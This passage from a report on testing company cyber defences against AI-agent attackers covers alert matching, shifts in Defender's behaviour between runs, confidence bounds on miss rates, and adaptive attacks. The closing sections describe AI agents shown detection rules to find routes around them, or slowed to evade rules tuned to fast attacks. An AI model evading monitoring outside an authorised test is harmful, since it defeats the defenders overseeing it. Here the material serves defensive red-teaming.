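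A test should also match each alert to an attack step. A Defender rule against credential theft fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts at it. Harmless Windows processes had set off most of the blocks, and none came within a minute of a matching attempt, so the 15% ratio is not a detection rate. The true rate is unclear, because Defender reports repeated blocks of the same process only once an hour.

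The product's behaviour also changed between tests. In two runs two days apart, with the same settings, the number of automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991. Alerts left over from earlier runs may explain part of the increase. In early trials, leftover alerts had led Defender to treat the laboratory's machines as so suspicious that it stopped later attacks almost at once. A company that skips the reset between tests could mistake this for an excellent defence. Vendors can also change their products at any time, so an earlier good result may no longer hold.

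### How much a small test proves

Suppose the defences catch all 20 of 20 test intrusions. If they really miss a share m of such intrusions, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make a perfect run happen only 5% of the time:

> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Intrusions caught without a miss | The true miss rate could still be |
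|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if the defences catch every attack in 20 tests, they might still miss one intrusion in seven. Getting that possible miss rate below 5% takes 59 tests with no misses, or 93 with one miss. At one to two hours per attack, as in the Defender experiment, 59 tests would take 59 to 118 hours, plus the time for resets. A small company could more easily run a few tests to find gaps, without claiming a miss rate.

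Balassone and colleagues recorded four misses in 17 usable runs. By the same kind of calculation, that result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 7% to 50%. The range assumes the runs were independent repeats of one test, but they covered two networks and two defenders.

Runs of one agent along the same route aren't independent either, so 59 of them are closer to a single test than to 59 separate ones. Changing the agent's instructions may not add much variety, since the five imitated groups all opened with the same scanning and password guessing. A better set of tests would vary the model, the starting access and the target.

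### Attackers who adapt

The calculation also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker can change its methods after a failure, or practise against the same security product, as the Russian group GTG-20006 did with its malware. Suppose the defences miss 5% of attacks that use known tools, but a third of real attacks are adapted and the defences miss half of those. The overall miss rate is then 20%, and running more tests with known tools would not reveal it.

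Testers can better imitate an attacker that adapts to the defences by showing their AI agent the company's detection rules and letting it look for another route. They can also slow the agent down to find out which rules work only against fast attacks. If the agent gets through, the team learns which rule to repair, but it still can't predict from the result what a different attacker would try.

None of these experiments tested an agent that was trying to avoid detection against a human security team that had to keep a working company running. The Alias Robotics defenders were AI models, and the university's IT department knew about the test. It is therefore unknown how often an ordinary team would notice such an agent, or how much the team would have to disrupt the company's services to stop it. Military exercises could provide some of this evidence if their organisers published detection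 times. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an exercise that now includes AI agents, although its purpose is to train attackers.
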